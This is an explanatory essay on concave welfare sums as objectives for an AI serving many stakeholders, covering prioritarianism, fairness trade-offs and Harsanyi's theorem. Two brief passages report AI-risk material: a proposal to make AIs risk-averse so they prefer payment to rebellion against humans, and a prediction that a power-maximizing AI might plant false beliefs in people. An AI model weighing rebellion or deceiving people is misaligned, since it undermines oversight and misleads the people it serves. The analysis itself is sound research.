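# Does Maximizing Summed Concave Welfare Make an AI Fair and Cooperative Toward Its Many Stakeholders?

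## What is the proposal, and what is claimed for it?

A concave welfare sum is a rule for deciding on behalf of many people. It takes a score for how well each option would turn out for each person, applies a function that rises more and more slowly to each score, adds the results for each option, and picks the option with the largest total. A gain to someone badly off therefore raises the total by more than an equal gain to someone well off. Philosophers call the underlying view prioritarianism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defines by this formula. Some AI researchers have proposed the same formula as the objective of an AI that serves many people, hoping it would make the AI fair and cooperative.

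A stakeholder is a person, group or institution whose interests the AI should count. A stakeholder's utility is a number for how good an outcome is by that stakeholder's own standard. A welfare function turns everyone's utilities into one number for the AI to maximize. The simplest is the utilitarian rule, which adds the utilities unchanged. A concave function is one whose increases shrink as its input grows. For example, raising a square root from 0 to 1 takes one unit of input, raising it from 1 to 2 takes three more, and raising it from 2 to 3 takes another five. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no available alternative would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off.

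An AI needs a welfare function once its choices affect people other than its operator. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it also considers the welfare of everyone it affects. Their example of direct alignment without social alignment is a recommendation system that maximizes engagement on a social network but increases political polarization, which its operator does not mind. Their benchmark is "ideal social alignment," in which society has a complete ranking of all the relevant choices and builds and controls the AI itself. A welfare function expresses such a ranking as a score, which suits developers because they already train systems to maximize scores. Korinek and Balwit do not think the benchmark is attainable, and they warn that a bad welfare function does harm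 even when the intentions behind it are good. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) raises the practical question of which aggregation rule developers should use for deployed models and what that rule guarantees.

### Hibbard's three equations

Bill Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, reaches the concave sum by trying two simpler rules first. His AI learns a statistical model of human society, because he thinks people cannot write their own values down accurately as rules. It then asks the simulated version of each person to rate possible futures from 0 to 1. Write u₁ to uₙ for the ratings that n people give one future. Hibbard's equation 7.11 takes their average:

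welfare = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

With a fixed population, dividing by n does not change how outcomes rank, so maximizing the average is the same as maximizing the sum. Hibbard argues that averaging balances people's interests against each other and smooths out inconsistencies in any one person's ratings.

He then considers John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) offered an alternative to average utility. Rawls held that social and economic inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the least well-off. Equation 7.14 turns this into maximin, the rule that maximizes the utility of the worst-off stakeholder:

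welfare = the smallest of u₁, u₂, …, uₙ

Hibbard rejects maximin, partly on political grounds. Mature democracies give extra help to their poorest citizens, but none of them helps only the poorest. Maximin also fails in particular cases. Suppose one inconsolable person rates every possible future 0.05 and nobody ever rates one lower. The minimum is then 0.05 whatever the AI does, so it has no reason to prefer one future to another. A person who is certain to die poses a worse problem. If the AI scores the dead at 0, the minimum stays at 0. If it leaves the dead out of the count, it can raise the minimum by letting the unhappiest person die.

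Equation 7.15 is the compromise:

welfare = (f(u₁) + f(u₂) + … + f(uₙ)) / n

Here f maps numbers between 0 and 1 to numbers between 0 and 1, and its slope is always positive and always falling. The inconsolable person now adds the same amount to every total, so they don't affect the comparison. The AI can also give dead people a score of 0 and still have reason to help those who are alive.

The three equations can pick three different futures. Take three people and let f be the square root (which fits Hibbard's conditions except at exactly 0, where its slope is infinite):

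| Future | Utilities | Average (7.11) | Minimum (7.14) | Average square root (7.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.90, 0.20 | **0.67** | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.80, 0.70, 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 | **0.79** |
| C | 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45 | **0.45** | 0.67 |

Maximizing the average leaves one person miserable so that two others can have high scores. Under maximin, the first two people lose a great deal of welfare to raise the third from 0.40 to 0.45. The concave sum is highest for B.

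Hibbard compares f to progressive taxation and to means tests for welfare programmes, which already favour people with less. He also relies on f to protect minorities from a majority, though the degree of protection depends on the choice of f, which he leaves open. For example, suppose a policy lowers one person from 0.25 to 0.16 and raises each member of a majority from 0.64 to about 0.656. Under the plain sum, six beneficiaries are enough to justify the policy, but if f is the square root, it takes eleven. So f makes it harder to justify sacrificing someone, but a large enough majority can still outweigh the harm, which makes f a weaker protection than a constitutional right.

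### How curvature favours the worse-off

The tilt follows from the falling slope. Let a be a low utility, b a higher one and d an equal gain to either, and write f′ for the slope of f:

f(a + d) − f(a) = ∫₀ᵈ f′(a + t) dt
> ∫₀ᵈ f′(b + t) dt = f(b + d) − f(b)

The inequality holds because the function is steeper at a + t than at b + t throughout the gain. With the square root, a gain of 0.09 adds 0.100 to the total when it raises someone from 0.16, but only 0.054 when it raises someone from 0.64.

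Under the concave sum, moving utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one always counts as an improvement if nothing is lost and the gap between them shrinks. The plain sum is indifferent to such a transfer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, among rankings that depend only on people's well-being and treat everyone alike, only concave sums favor these transfers while also ensuring that people unaffected by a choice have no influence on it and that tiny changes in well-being don't overturn a clear verdict. This is a serious argument for using a concave sum, but it doesn't settle how concave the function should be, which can change which option ranks highest.

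An example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel shows how the result depends on the choice of concave function. A parent can move to the city, where a sick child would get treatment, or to a suburb that suits the healthy child better. The welfare numbers usually given for the healthy child and the sick child are 20 and 10 in the city, and 25 and 9 in the suburb. The plain sum favours the suburb, 34 to 30. Philosophers use the case to motivate giving extra weight to the worse-off child, but summing square roots still favours the suburb (8.00 to 7.63), as does summing logarithms. Summing −1/u, a more sharply curved function of each child's welfare u, narrowly favours the city.

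All these functions belong to one family. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, write it as f(u) = u^ρ/ρ, with the logarithm used at ρ = 0, where the formula is undefined. Setting ρ to 1 gives the plain sum, ½ gives the square root (up to a constant factor), and −1 gives −1/u. As ρ falls without limit, the rule approaches maximin. The logarithm gives Nash welfare, the product of everyone's utilities, because summing logarithms ranks outcomes in the same order as multiplying the utilities. *When to Ask a Question* (2026), a study of when generative AI tools should ask users for clarification, uses the same family but reverses the parameter's direction, so a higher value means more aversion to inequality.

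Ding and colleagues use the formula to decide whose preferences to ask about when human answers are scarce and an AI must guess the rest. "Utility" in their work means how accurately the training data represent a person's preferences. The choice of the single parameter ρ can be a strong ethical commitment. At one of their main settings, ρ = −5 with 0.5 added to every utility, an improvement for someone at 0.5 counts about seven and a half times as much as the same improvement for someone at 0.9, if the formula assigns both people equal weights.

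### Diminishing returns to money and to utility

Concavity has two different uses here, which people often confuse. A person's utility may be concave in resources, so that an extra hundred dollars does more for a poor person than for a rich one. The AI's f is concave in utility, so it gives extra weight to a benefit for the poor person even when that benefit is already measured correctly. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whose 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?* drew wide attention to the second idea, explained it by analogy with the first, saying that utility has "diminishing marginal moral importance".

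The two effects multiply. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their money, and f is the square root again. A dollar then produces ten times as much utility for someone with $100 as for someone with $10,000. f also gives that utility 3.2 times as much weight because the poorer person has less utility to begin with, so the dollar counts about 32 times as much. An AI that maximized the plain sum would already send the money to the poorer person, so we couldn't tell from that choice whether its f was concave. Parfit also points out that the claim about money has exceptions, since a richer person may sometimes benefit more from a resource. The claim about utility is a moral one, so facts about who benefits most cannot refute it.

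The confusion matters for anyone who sets f by asking people how much priority the worse-off should get. *Intuitions about declining marginal utility* (Greene and Baron, 2001) reports two studies in which subjects judged distributions of money or life expectancy and rated how good each amount would be for an individual. The subjects then judged distributions described in those ratings. They discounted the high end just as much as before, although the ratings already included the discount. Some of them may sincerely have held a prioritarian view, but Greene and Baron suggest that people apply to utility a habit they learned from goods. If so, setting f by survey would give it more curvature than people have reason to want.

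### From fairness to cooperation

The strongest claims for concave objectives concern cooperation, and they come from work that applies the concave function to different quantities. In *GTAlign*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to maximize √(UL), where U is the user's welfare and L is the model's. This objective ranks outcomes as Nash welfare does. They argue that it enforces fairness, because the score falls to zero if either side gets nothing, and that it captures cooperation better than a linear sum. On mathematics problems, their model reached a welfare score of 0.417 for the user and 0.611 for itself, against 0.292 and 0.626 for a model they trained on an equally weighted sum.

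The first model's split looks fairer, with only slightly less for the better-off side. Its plain total was also higher, 1.03 to 0.92, as it was on the other three test sets, so the model trained on the sum had not maximized it. The experiment therefore suggests that √(UL) was a better training signal in this setup, but it doesn't show which split each rule would pick if a system followed it exactly. L is also a weak proxy for a stakeholder's interests, because 40% of it rewards reasoning in the prescribed format and building a sound table of payoffs.

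Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training an AI to have diminishing returns to its own resources, so that it would take a sure $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Even with bad goals, such an AI would prefer a modest, likely payment to a risky rebellion. In one worked example, the AI puts the chance that a rebellion succeeds at 50% and the chance that humans keep their word at 51%, and an offer of about $394 is enough to keep it cooperative. This case for cooperation does not depend on fairness, because the diminishing returns apply to what the AI wants for itself. The AI could be easy to bargain with and still treat the people it serves very unequally.

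The broadest claim comes from a research agenda on training AIs with concave utility functions. Roland Pihlakas, in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, argues for one part of it, homeostasis, the way living things keep quantities such as temperature within a healthy range. The agenda would give an AI many objectives, some with a target range and the rest with diminishing returns, so that middling results on all of them beat extreme results on a few. A surplus on one objective should not make up for a shortfall on another, just as food does not make up for a lack of water. Supporters expect such an AI to be more balanced and more cooperative, since it gains little by hoarding resources and can leave more for others. They concede that it might be open to exploitation and that less restrained AIs might overpower it. If each objective is one stakeholder's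 utility, the agenda's claim becomes a claim about the concave welfare sum.

"Fair and cooperative" combines several claims that can fail separately. One is that the AI's choice is Pareto efficient. When outcomes are known, this follows from f being increasing, since any change that helps someone and hurts nobody raises the sum. It is harder to establish when outcomes are uncertain. Another claim is that the choice is fair, which requires more than favoring the worse-off. Parfit compares being badly off to being at high altitude, where breathing is hard whether or not anyone lives lower down. The concave sum likewise responds to how low a person's level of welfare is, not to the gap between people as such.

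A choice could be efficient and fair by some outside standard and still leave a stakeholder worse off than with no joint arrangement, so whether everyone would accept the AI's service needs its own test. Whether stakeholders would be honest about their utilities also needs a test. The formula takes utilities as given, but in practice they come from the stakeholders or from an AI's guesses about them, and a rule that favours whoever seems worse off gives people a reason to seem worse off. The last claim is that separate AIs that all follow the rule would cooperate with one another, even if each adds up the welfare of a different group.

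## Does the welfare-maximizing choice divide benefits fairly?

When outcomes are known, maximizing any increasing welfare sum gives a Pareto efficient outcome, because an alternative that was better for someone and worse for no one would have a larger total. This is true of the plain sum and every concave sum, but also of a sum of squares, which favours people who are already well off. In *Cardinal Welfarism*, the economist Hervé Moulin describes efficiency as "orthogonal to distributive concerns", since giving everything to one person is usually efficient.

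### Four efficient ways to share computing time

Suppose an AI has 100 units of computing time to share between two stakeholders, A and B. A's utility from x units is 2√x, and B's is √x. Both have diminishing returns, but A gets twice as much utility as B from the same amount of time. Every split that uses all 100 units is efficient, because neither can gain unless the other loses.

Let A have x units of time and B have y = 100 − x. A welfare sum is largest when giving A a little more time would raise it by as much as giving B the same extra time.

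- **Plain sum.** Extra time adds 1/√x to the total if A gets it and 1/(2√y) if B does. These are equal when √x = 2√y, so x = 4y. A gets 80 units and B gets 20.
- **Sum of logarithms.** A's term is log(2√x) = log 2 + ½ log x, and B's is ½ log y. The 2 has become a constant, which doesn't affect the choice. Extra time adds 1/(2x) or 1/(2y), so each person gets 50.
- **Sum of −1/utility.** Extra time adds 1/(4x^1.5) or 1/(2y^1.5). These are equal when y^1.5 = 2x^1.5, so y is about 1.59 times x. A gets about 39 units and B about 61.
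- **Maximin.** If one person had less utility than the other, moving time to that person would raise the minimum. The best split therefore makes 2√x equal to √y, so y = 4x. A gets 20 and B gets 80.

| Rule | A's time | B's time | A's utility | B's utility | Plain total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 80 | 20 | 17.9 | 4.5 | 22.4 |
| Sum of logarithms | 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 7.1 | 21.2 |
| Sum of −1/utility | 39 | 61 | 12.4 | 7.8 | 20.3 |
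| Maximin | 20 | 80 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 17.9 |

(Maximin is efficient here, but it isn't a sum and can be indifferent between an efficient outcome and a wasteful one. Economists usually break such ties by looking at the next worst-off person.)

A concave f does not guarantee that the worse-off person gets at least as much as the better-off person. With the square root as f, A gets about 61 units of time and B about 39. B gets more than under the plain sum, but A still ends up with far more utility.

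### Sen's objection

Diminishing returns don't always make the plain sum egalitarian, though people often expect them to. If A and B had the same utility function, maximizing the sum would split the time equally. When their functions differ, it equalizes the utility each gets from their last unit of time, which can favour whoever turns resources into utility best.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made this objection in *On Economic Inequality* (1973). He imagined a disabled person who gets half as much utility as someone else from any given income. Maximizing the plain sum of utilities gives the disabled person less income, so that person is worse off because of both the disability and the distribution. Sen instead proposed a "weak equity axiom", which says that a person who would be worse off than another at every equal level of income should get more income.

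In the computing-time example, this axiom requires B to get more than 50 units. Maximizing the plain sum, the sum of square roots or the sum of logarithms doesn't give B that much. In the family u^ρ/ρ, every negative ρ passes in this example, but no fixed ρ passes in all cases. For example, suppose A's utility from x units were 2 + x, and B's from y units were 1 + y/10,000. B would be worse off than A at any equal split, yet maximizing the sum of −1/utility (ρ = −1) would give A about 98 units and B about 2. It's debatable whether this is a fault in the rule. An equal split would raise B's utility by only about 0.005 and lower A's by about 48, so a critic could say that the axiom is too demanding.

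A more concave welfare function doesn't help if utility is the wrong thing to measure. In a 1979 lecture, *Equality of What?*, Sen pointed out that a disabled person with a cheerful temperament may not have low utility. Even maximin would then give that person no extra help with the disability.

### How strongly to favour the worse-off

Economists call u^ρ/ρ the isoelastic family and often name it after Anthony Atkinson, who used it in 1970 to measure income inequality. They usually write it with α = 1 − ρ, so a higher α gives more priority to the worse-off. The plain sum has α = 0, the logarithm has α = 1, and −1/utility has α = 2. The slope of f at utility u is u^(−α), so doubling a person's utility divides the weight on their next small gain by 2^α.

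Moulin singles out this family among concave sums by also requiring that the ranking of outcomes stay the same when everyone's utility is multiplied by the same positive number. Only positive powers up to 1, negative powers and the logarithm meet this requirement.

When welfare is the sum of a continuous function f of each person's utility, f is concave exactly when the sum satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle, which says that a lossless transfer of utility that narrows the gap between two people never makes an outcome worse. If two people have utilities a and b, giving each of them the average is such a transfer, so the principle requires 2f((a + b)/2) to be at least f(a) + f(b). A continuous function that meets this condition for every a and b is concave. A sum of squares violates the principle because (a + b)² + 0² is larger than a² + b² when a and b are positive. In the computing-time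 example, maximizing the sum of squares would give A all 100 units.

The Pigou–Dalton principle covers only transfers that leave total utility unchanged, and most real transfers change it. In moving from the 80/20 split to the 50/50 split, A loses 3.7 units of utility and B gains only 2.6. The principle doesn't settle whether that is an improvement, which depends on α. At the 80/20 split A has four times B's utility, so a small gain for B counts 4^α times as much as the same gain for A.

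### The price of fairness

In 2011, Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis introduced the "price of fairness" to measure these losses. It is the fraction of the largest possible plain total that is lost under a fairer rule. In the computing-time example, it is 5% for the sum of logarithms, 9% for the sum of −1/utility and 20% for maximin.

They also proved how high the price can go. For n people who could each reach the same maximum utility, with a convex set of possible outcomes, the bounds are:

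sum of logarithms: at most 1 − (2√n − 1)/n
maximin: at most 1 − 4n/(n + 1)²

A variation on one of Moulin's examples reaches the first bound. Suppose 25 people share a radio, and each person's utility is the fraction of the time it plays their favourite station. Five people like the same station, and the other 20 each like a different one. Maximizing the plain sum means playing the shared station all day, for a total of 5. Maximizing the sum of logarithms gives each station time in proportion to its fans, so the five hear theirs 20% of the time and everyone else hears theirs 4% of the time. The total is then 1.8, which is 64% lower and equals the bound for n = 25.

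The worst case for maximin has 13 fans of the shared station and 12 people with separate favourites. Maximin plays all 13 stations equally, which reduces the total from 13 to about 1.9, a loss of 85%. According to *Tight bounds for the price of fairness* (2025), the bound is exact for any n under maximin and when n is a perfect square under logarithms.

These formulas assume that everyone has the same maximum utility, so they don't cover the computing-time example, where A could reach 20 and B only 10. With equal maximums, maximin could reduce two people's total utility by at most 11%, not 20%. *The tight bound for the price of fairness* (2024) gives exact bounds for both rules when the maximums differ.

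A high price of fairness isn't necessarily a reason to reject a rule. The measure values only the plain total, and in the radio example the 64% loss is what it takes for 20 of the 25 people to hear their station at all. Efficiency also comes at the expense of fairness. *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2012) studies both losses for the whole isoelastic family. In the worst case, the fraction of the best plain total retained shrinks in proportion to n^(−α/(α+1)). The worst-off person's utility, as a fraction of what maximin would guarantee, shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/α).

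With logarithms, these fractions are of order 1/√n and 1/n. For an AI with a million users, the logarithm could leave someone with roughly a millionth of what maximin would give them. These are worst cases, and the losses in an actual problem may be much smaller. Bertsimas and colleagues recommend the bounds to managers who must choose α once and apply it to many decisions. They tested the approach on the allocation of takeoff and landing slots among airlines.

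### What a sum of utilities cannot register

All these rules are forms of welfarism, the view that only the distribution of individual welfare matters when comparing outcomes. If two outcomes give everyone the same utilities, every welfare sum scores them equally, whatever its curvature, even if they differ in other ways that people care about.

Envy is one of them. Under the 50/50 split, A has a utility of 14.1 and B has 7.1, and neither would gain by swapping shares. Now suppose A and B use time equally well, each with utility √x, and A holds 200 units while B holds 50. Their utilities are the same as before, but B would much prefer A's share. Moulin notes that a test for envy does not fit within welfarism because it compares what people hold, not how well off they are.

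Desert and rights likewise affect the sum only if they change someone's utility. With utilities fixed, the sum is the same whether B gets less from computing time because of a disability or because B never bothered to learn the software. It is also the same whether or not B paid for half the machine, and whether A won the larger share in a fair draw or took it by breaking into the scheduler.

The sum also doesn't depend on what kind of interest the utilities measure. Moulin returns to the radio with five stations, where each person likes exactly one. If the stations play music, dividing the time in proportion to the number of fans seems reasonable. If each station carries news from a different hometown and the listeners are far from home, equal time seems more appealing. If the five groups are in five sinking boats and a rescuer can reach only one, Moulin thinks the rescuer should go to the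 fullest boat. The numbers could be identical in all three cases, yet the sum of logarithms suits the first, maximin the second and the plain sum the third. So an AI that always used one curvature would get some of these cases wrong by Moulin's standard.

Welfarists can reply that envy and unfair treatment cause distress, which counts as a loss of utility. They can also defend rights and rewards for effort as rules that make people better off over time, since few people would invest in a machine that others could take. Neither reply covers a violation that nobody discovers and that has no later effects.

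Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell offered a more ambitious reply in 2001. They considered a method of evaluation that ranks X above Y even though everyone has the same utility in both, perhaps because Y violates a right. If Y is then improved by a tiny benefit for everyone, and small changes can't overturn a clear ranking, the method still prefers X, although everyone would be better off with the improved Y. They concluded that anyone who gives weight to something other than welfare must sometimes accept an outcome that is worse for everyone. A defender of rights can answer that people may waive their rights, so unanimous consent to the improved Y would remove the objection to it.

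Moulin's own defence is narrower, because he applies welfare functions to small problems with an objective measure of benefit, such as the distance to a post office or the amount of a vitamin that someone needs. When they are applied to a person's life as a whole, he takes seriously the objection that people are partly responsible for their own welfare. Rawls tried to allow for this by measuring people's shares of "primary goods", such as income and education, instead of their happiness. Moulin replies that combining those goods into one index imposes the same trade-offs on everybody, including people who would give up some health for more money. An AI that serves the general public would face these problems, while one that only schedules a shared computer might avoid most of them.

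### Protecting a person's last choice

Some researchers have tried to build protection for individuals into the sum itself. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes an AI that maximizes a concave sum of people's power, where power means the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. The idea comes from Sen's capability approach, which focuses on what people are able to do and be. This measure would reflect a person's disability even if they had a cheerful temperament.

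They measure power in bits. A person who can choose for certain among m outcomes has log₂ m bits, so a choice between two outcomes is 1 bit and having no choice is 0. Goals that a person can reach only with some probability, or only after a delay, count for less. If I₁ to Iₙ are the power levels of n people, the AI ranks situations at a given moment by:

−(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + … + 2^(−ξIₙ))

The positive parameter ξ sets the aversion to inequality. Since 2^I is the effective number of goals a person can attain, the formula belongs to the isoelastic family, with that number as utility and α = 1 + ξ. At ξ = 1, it has the same form as the sum of −1/utility.

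Each person's term is always below zero, however powerful they become, which limits how much gains to others can offset one person's loss. Suppose one person and k others all start with 1 bit, so together they contribute −(k + 1) × 2^(−ξ) to the total. If the first person falls to 0 bits, that person's term becomes −1. The other k terms can approach zero but never reach it, so the group's new contribution is below −1. If k is at most 2^ξ − 1, the original contribution was at least −1, so no gain to the k others can offset the loss.

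This is a stronger protection than the square root gives, but it depends heavily on ξ. It holds against gains to seven others at ξ = 3, but against gains to only one at ξ = 1. With ξ = 1, taking away the first person's only choice would be justified if two others each went from 1 bit to 3 bits, or from two options to eight, because the total would rise from −1.5 to −1.25. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the proposal, gave ξ = 1 as an example of a value that protects a person's last bit of power.

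Protecting one person against gains to everyone else alive would take a ξ of about 33. A small gain to someone with 1 bit would then count more than eight billion times as much as the same gain to someone with 2 bits. The rule would be close to maximin and, like maximin, would tend to let one person whom nobody can help much determine the decision. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their aversion to inequality may look extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

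Their objective still doesn't depend on how an outcome comes about. They expect that the AI might give people false beliefs about one another's behaviour if accurate beliefs would leave them less able to reach their goals. They also predict that it would usually divide resources equally between two people, but if power rises steeply enough with resources, it would divide them unequally and might give everything to one person.

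### Which compromise people prefer

If philosophical argument doesn't settle how much priority the worse-off should get, developers could ask people. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) compared the plain sum of utilities with their product, called Nash welfare. They asked adults in the United States to choose the "best compromise" among three health proposals affecting three equally large groups. The proposals cut waiting times, travel times or costs, or added years of life. In one scenario, one proposal would save each group $51 per medical visit, and another would save two groups $101 and the third $1. Nash welfare is higher under the first proposal, but the sum is higher under the second.

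Some participants saw charts. One type showed each proposal's sum as an area, and another showed its product as a volume. Where the two rules disagreed, the participants chose as follows:

| Charts shown | Chose the product's option | Chose the sum's option |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% |
| Both | 73% | 11% |
| None | 54% | 17% |

Random guessing would give 33%. The product did best among people who saw only the area chart, which illustrates the sum, so the charts probably didn't create the preference. Participants also preferred the product to maximin and to a version of the sum with a penalty for inequality. The result without charts is less reliable, because only 42% of that group chose the best option when the sum and the product agreed on it. GPT-4 favoured the product even more strongly than people did, but in the main set of scenarios where the rules agreed,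 it beat chance in only one of four conditions.

The experiment is weaker evidence about concave sums of utility, because its numbers were dollars, minutes, days and years rather than utility. If each group's utility is the square root of its savings, the plain sum of utilities is 21.4 for the equal proposal and 21.1 for the unequal one, so someone who cared only about that sum could have chosen the equal proposal. Greene and Baron found the same confusion between goods and utility. The word "compromise" may also have led people towards balanced options. The product also depends on where each group's zero lies, which Moore and colleagues fixed in advance by assigning a value of 1 to what each group would get without an agreement.

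The two rules often give the same result in practice. When Moore and colleagues applied both to existing datasets, the results differed in 89 of 12,600 cases from the Moral Machine, a collection of dilemmas for self-driving cars, and in 1,521 of 98,694 cases from a dataset of everyday moral dilemmas.

### Offering several curvatures

Developers can see what different curvatures would do before choosing one. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, compute a small "portfolio" of policies that includes a near-optimal policy for every curvature from the plain sum to maximin. Decision-makers can then compare what each policy does for each group.

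A policy's score is the utility level that would be just as good if everyone had it. This score ranks policies the same way as the isoelastic sum, and it rises or stays the same as aversion to inequality falls. The algorithm starts near maximin, finds the best policy there, and keeps it until the best available score might have risen too far above that policy's score. It then adds a new policy. If the largest possible reward is κ times the smallest, the best score can rise by a factor of at most κ over the whole range of inequality aversion. The number of policies needed to get at least a fraction q of the best score everywhere in that range therefore grows at most in proportion to ln κ / ln(1/q).

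In all three of their tests, they chose from finite sets of trained policies, and no portfolio needed more than ten. One test used data from an Indian maternal health programme in which health workers can call only some of the enrolled women each week. A single policy reached at least 92% of the best score at every curvature they checked, and a portfolio of two reached 98%. In a simulation of disaster relief for 12 groups of neighbourhoods, one policy reached 71%, two reached 90% and four reached 99.8%. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, also recommend portfolios as a way to avoid committing to one definition of social welfare in advance.

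A policy can score well at every curvature and still treat a particular person very differently than the best policy would. In the computing-time example, the 39/61 split comes within 13% of the best score at every curvature from the plain sum to maximin, so a portfolio with that tolerance would need no other option. Yet compared with the split that maximizes the plain sum, it gives A less than half as much time and B three times as much. Decision-makers who saw only the 39/61 split would not learn that A's and B's shares were in dispute.

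## Does the choice stay efficient when outcomes are uncertain or beliefs differ?

When the AI knows what each option will lead to, maximizing any concave welfare sum gives an efficient outcome. When it doesn't know, people can judge efficiency afterwards, from the outcome, or beforehand, from the plan. A plan is efficient beforehand if no other plan would raise someone's expected utility (the probability-weighted average of their possible utilities) without lowering anyone else's. People have to accept or reject a plan before they know its outcome, so they have reason to care about efficiency beforehand, but maximizing a strictly concave sum does not guarantee it.

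### Harsanyi's theorem

The reason lies in a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). It concerns lotteries, meaning options whose possible outcomes have probabilities that everyone accepts. Applied to an AI, its assumptions are:

- Each stakeholder prefers whichever lottery gives them the higher expected utility.
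- The AI also maximizes an expected value, using some number of its own for each outcome.
- The AI respects unanimity. If every stakeholder is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the AI. If at least one stakeholder prefers the first lottery and nobody prefers the second, the AI prefers the first.

Mongin and Pivato (2016), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, give the conclusion in this form, where U₁ to Uₙ are the stakeholders' expected utilities and the weights a₁ to aₙ are positive:

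AI's value = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

The proof starts with two lotteries that give every stakeholder the same expected utility. Every stakeholder is indifferent between them, so the AI must value them equally. The value the AI assigns to a lottery is therefore a function G of only the list of stakeholders' expected utilities.

Now let a fair coin decide between a lottery with list u and a lottery with list v. Each stakeholder's expected utility is then halfway between the two lists. The AI maximizes an expected value too, so its value must also be halfway:

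G(½u + ½v) = ½G(u) + ½G(v)

The same holds for coins with any bias, and only a weighted sum plus a constant has this property. Unanimous preference then lets us choose positive weights. According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, which led later authors to supply several other proofs.

A sum of square roots breaks the halfway rule. It equals 1 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1), but about 1.41 at their midpoint, (½, ½). Any strictly concave f fails in the same way, so an AI that uses one must give up either expected-value maximization or respect for unanimity. If f is strongly curved, the AI can't keep both even approximately. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that an expected-utility ranking that violates unanimity only slightly must still be close to a weighted sum.

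The theorem leaves the weights open. Making them equal requires a further judgement about how to compare utilities between people.

### A coin that both people prefer

Suppose an AI must choose between a fair coin flip that gives one of two people a utility of 1 and the other 0, and an option that gives each of them 0.4 for certain. It can apply f, the square root, in two ways. In the ex post approach, it adds up f of the utilities in each outcome and then takes the expected total. In the ex ante approach, it works out each person's expected utility first, applies f to each, and adds the results.

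| Option | Each person's expected utility | Expected sum of square roots | Sum of square roots of expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | **0.5** | 1.00 | **1.41** |
| 0.4 each | 0.4 | **1.26** | 1.26 |

Both people prefer the coin, but an AI that maximizes the expected sum of square roots would choose any certain amount above 0.25 each, even though the coin is worth 0.5 to each of them. This conflict can arise even when no one would end up with nothing. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, one option leaves two people with 81 and 9, and the other leaves them with 64 and 25, with even chances of who gets which. Each person expects 45 from the first option and 44.5 from the second, but the AI would choose the second because its sum of square roots is 13, compared with 12 for the first.

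Applying f to expected utilities picks the coin, as the last column shows. But if the AI could still switch to 0.4 each after the coin landed, it would, because switching would raise the sum from 1 to 1.26. Stakeholders who foresaw this would know that the coin was worth only 0.4 to each of them.

Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, proves that for every strictly concave f there is a case in which a chance event comes first, the AI chooses afterwards, and its choices leave everyone with lower expected well-being than another plan would have.

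The AI could avoid this by judging all its plans from one fixed moment and sticking to the best plan. Gustafsson objects that the choice of moment is arbitrary. If each decision-maker judges plans from the moment of its own first decision, an AI that starts work after the coin has landed will ignore the coin, and several such AIs can together carry out the plan that is worse for everyone. Judging plans from the beginning of time avoids that problem, but people who might never have existed may have had no expected utility then.

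### Fair chances and fair outcomes

The economist Peter Diamond had already criticized the second of Harsanyi's assumptions, that society should maximize an expected value. In his 1967 example, someone must either give a prize to A or toss a coin to decide whether A or B gets it. If the prize is worth 1 to whoever gets it, the plain sum is 1 either way. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives B a "fair shake".

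The AI favours the toss only if it applies the concave function f to each person's expected utility. If it instead applies f to the final utilities and then takes the expectation, the expected sum of square roots is the same with or without the toss, because one person ends up with 1 and the other with 0 either way.

Harsanyi replied that society should meet the ordinary standards of rational choice, but Sen pointed out that the example called those standards into question. The philosopher John Broome proposed counting unfair treatment as part of B's utility. The two options would then differ in their outcomes, and an AI could prefer the toss while still maximizing an expected value.

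*Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2009) describes a less appealing consequence of judging by expected utilities. Suppose climate change will either harm the high latitudes and benefit the low latitudes or do the reverse, and the distribution of well-being will be much worse in both cases. If each person's possible gain balances their possible loss, nobody's expected utility falls. A rule that applies f to expected utilities then rates the change as harmless, but the same rule will rate it as a catastrophe once the harmed regions are known.

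He therefore prefers to judge by outcomes, and defends this by imagining an adviser who shares the decision-maker's values and knows everything. In the coin example, such an adviser would recommend 0.4 each whether the coin was going to land heads or tails, so the AI can work out the recommendation without the adviser. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, use this kind of reasoning to argue against always deferring to unanimous expectations. One of their cases, a 2009 decision about mammograms by a US task force on preventive medicine, is meant to illustrate choices in which one option has somewhat lower expected value for each person but is much better for those who end up worst off.

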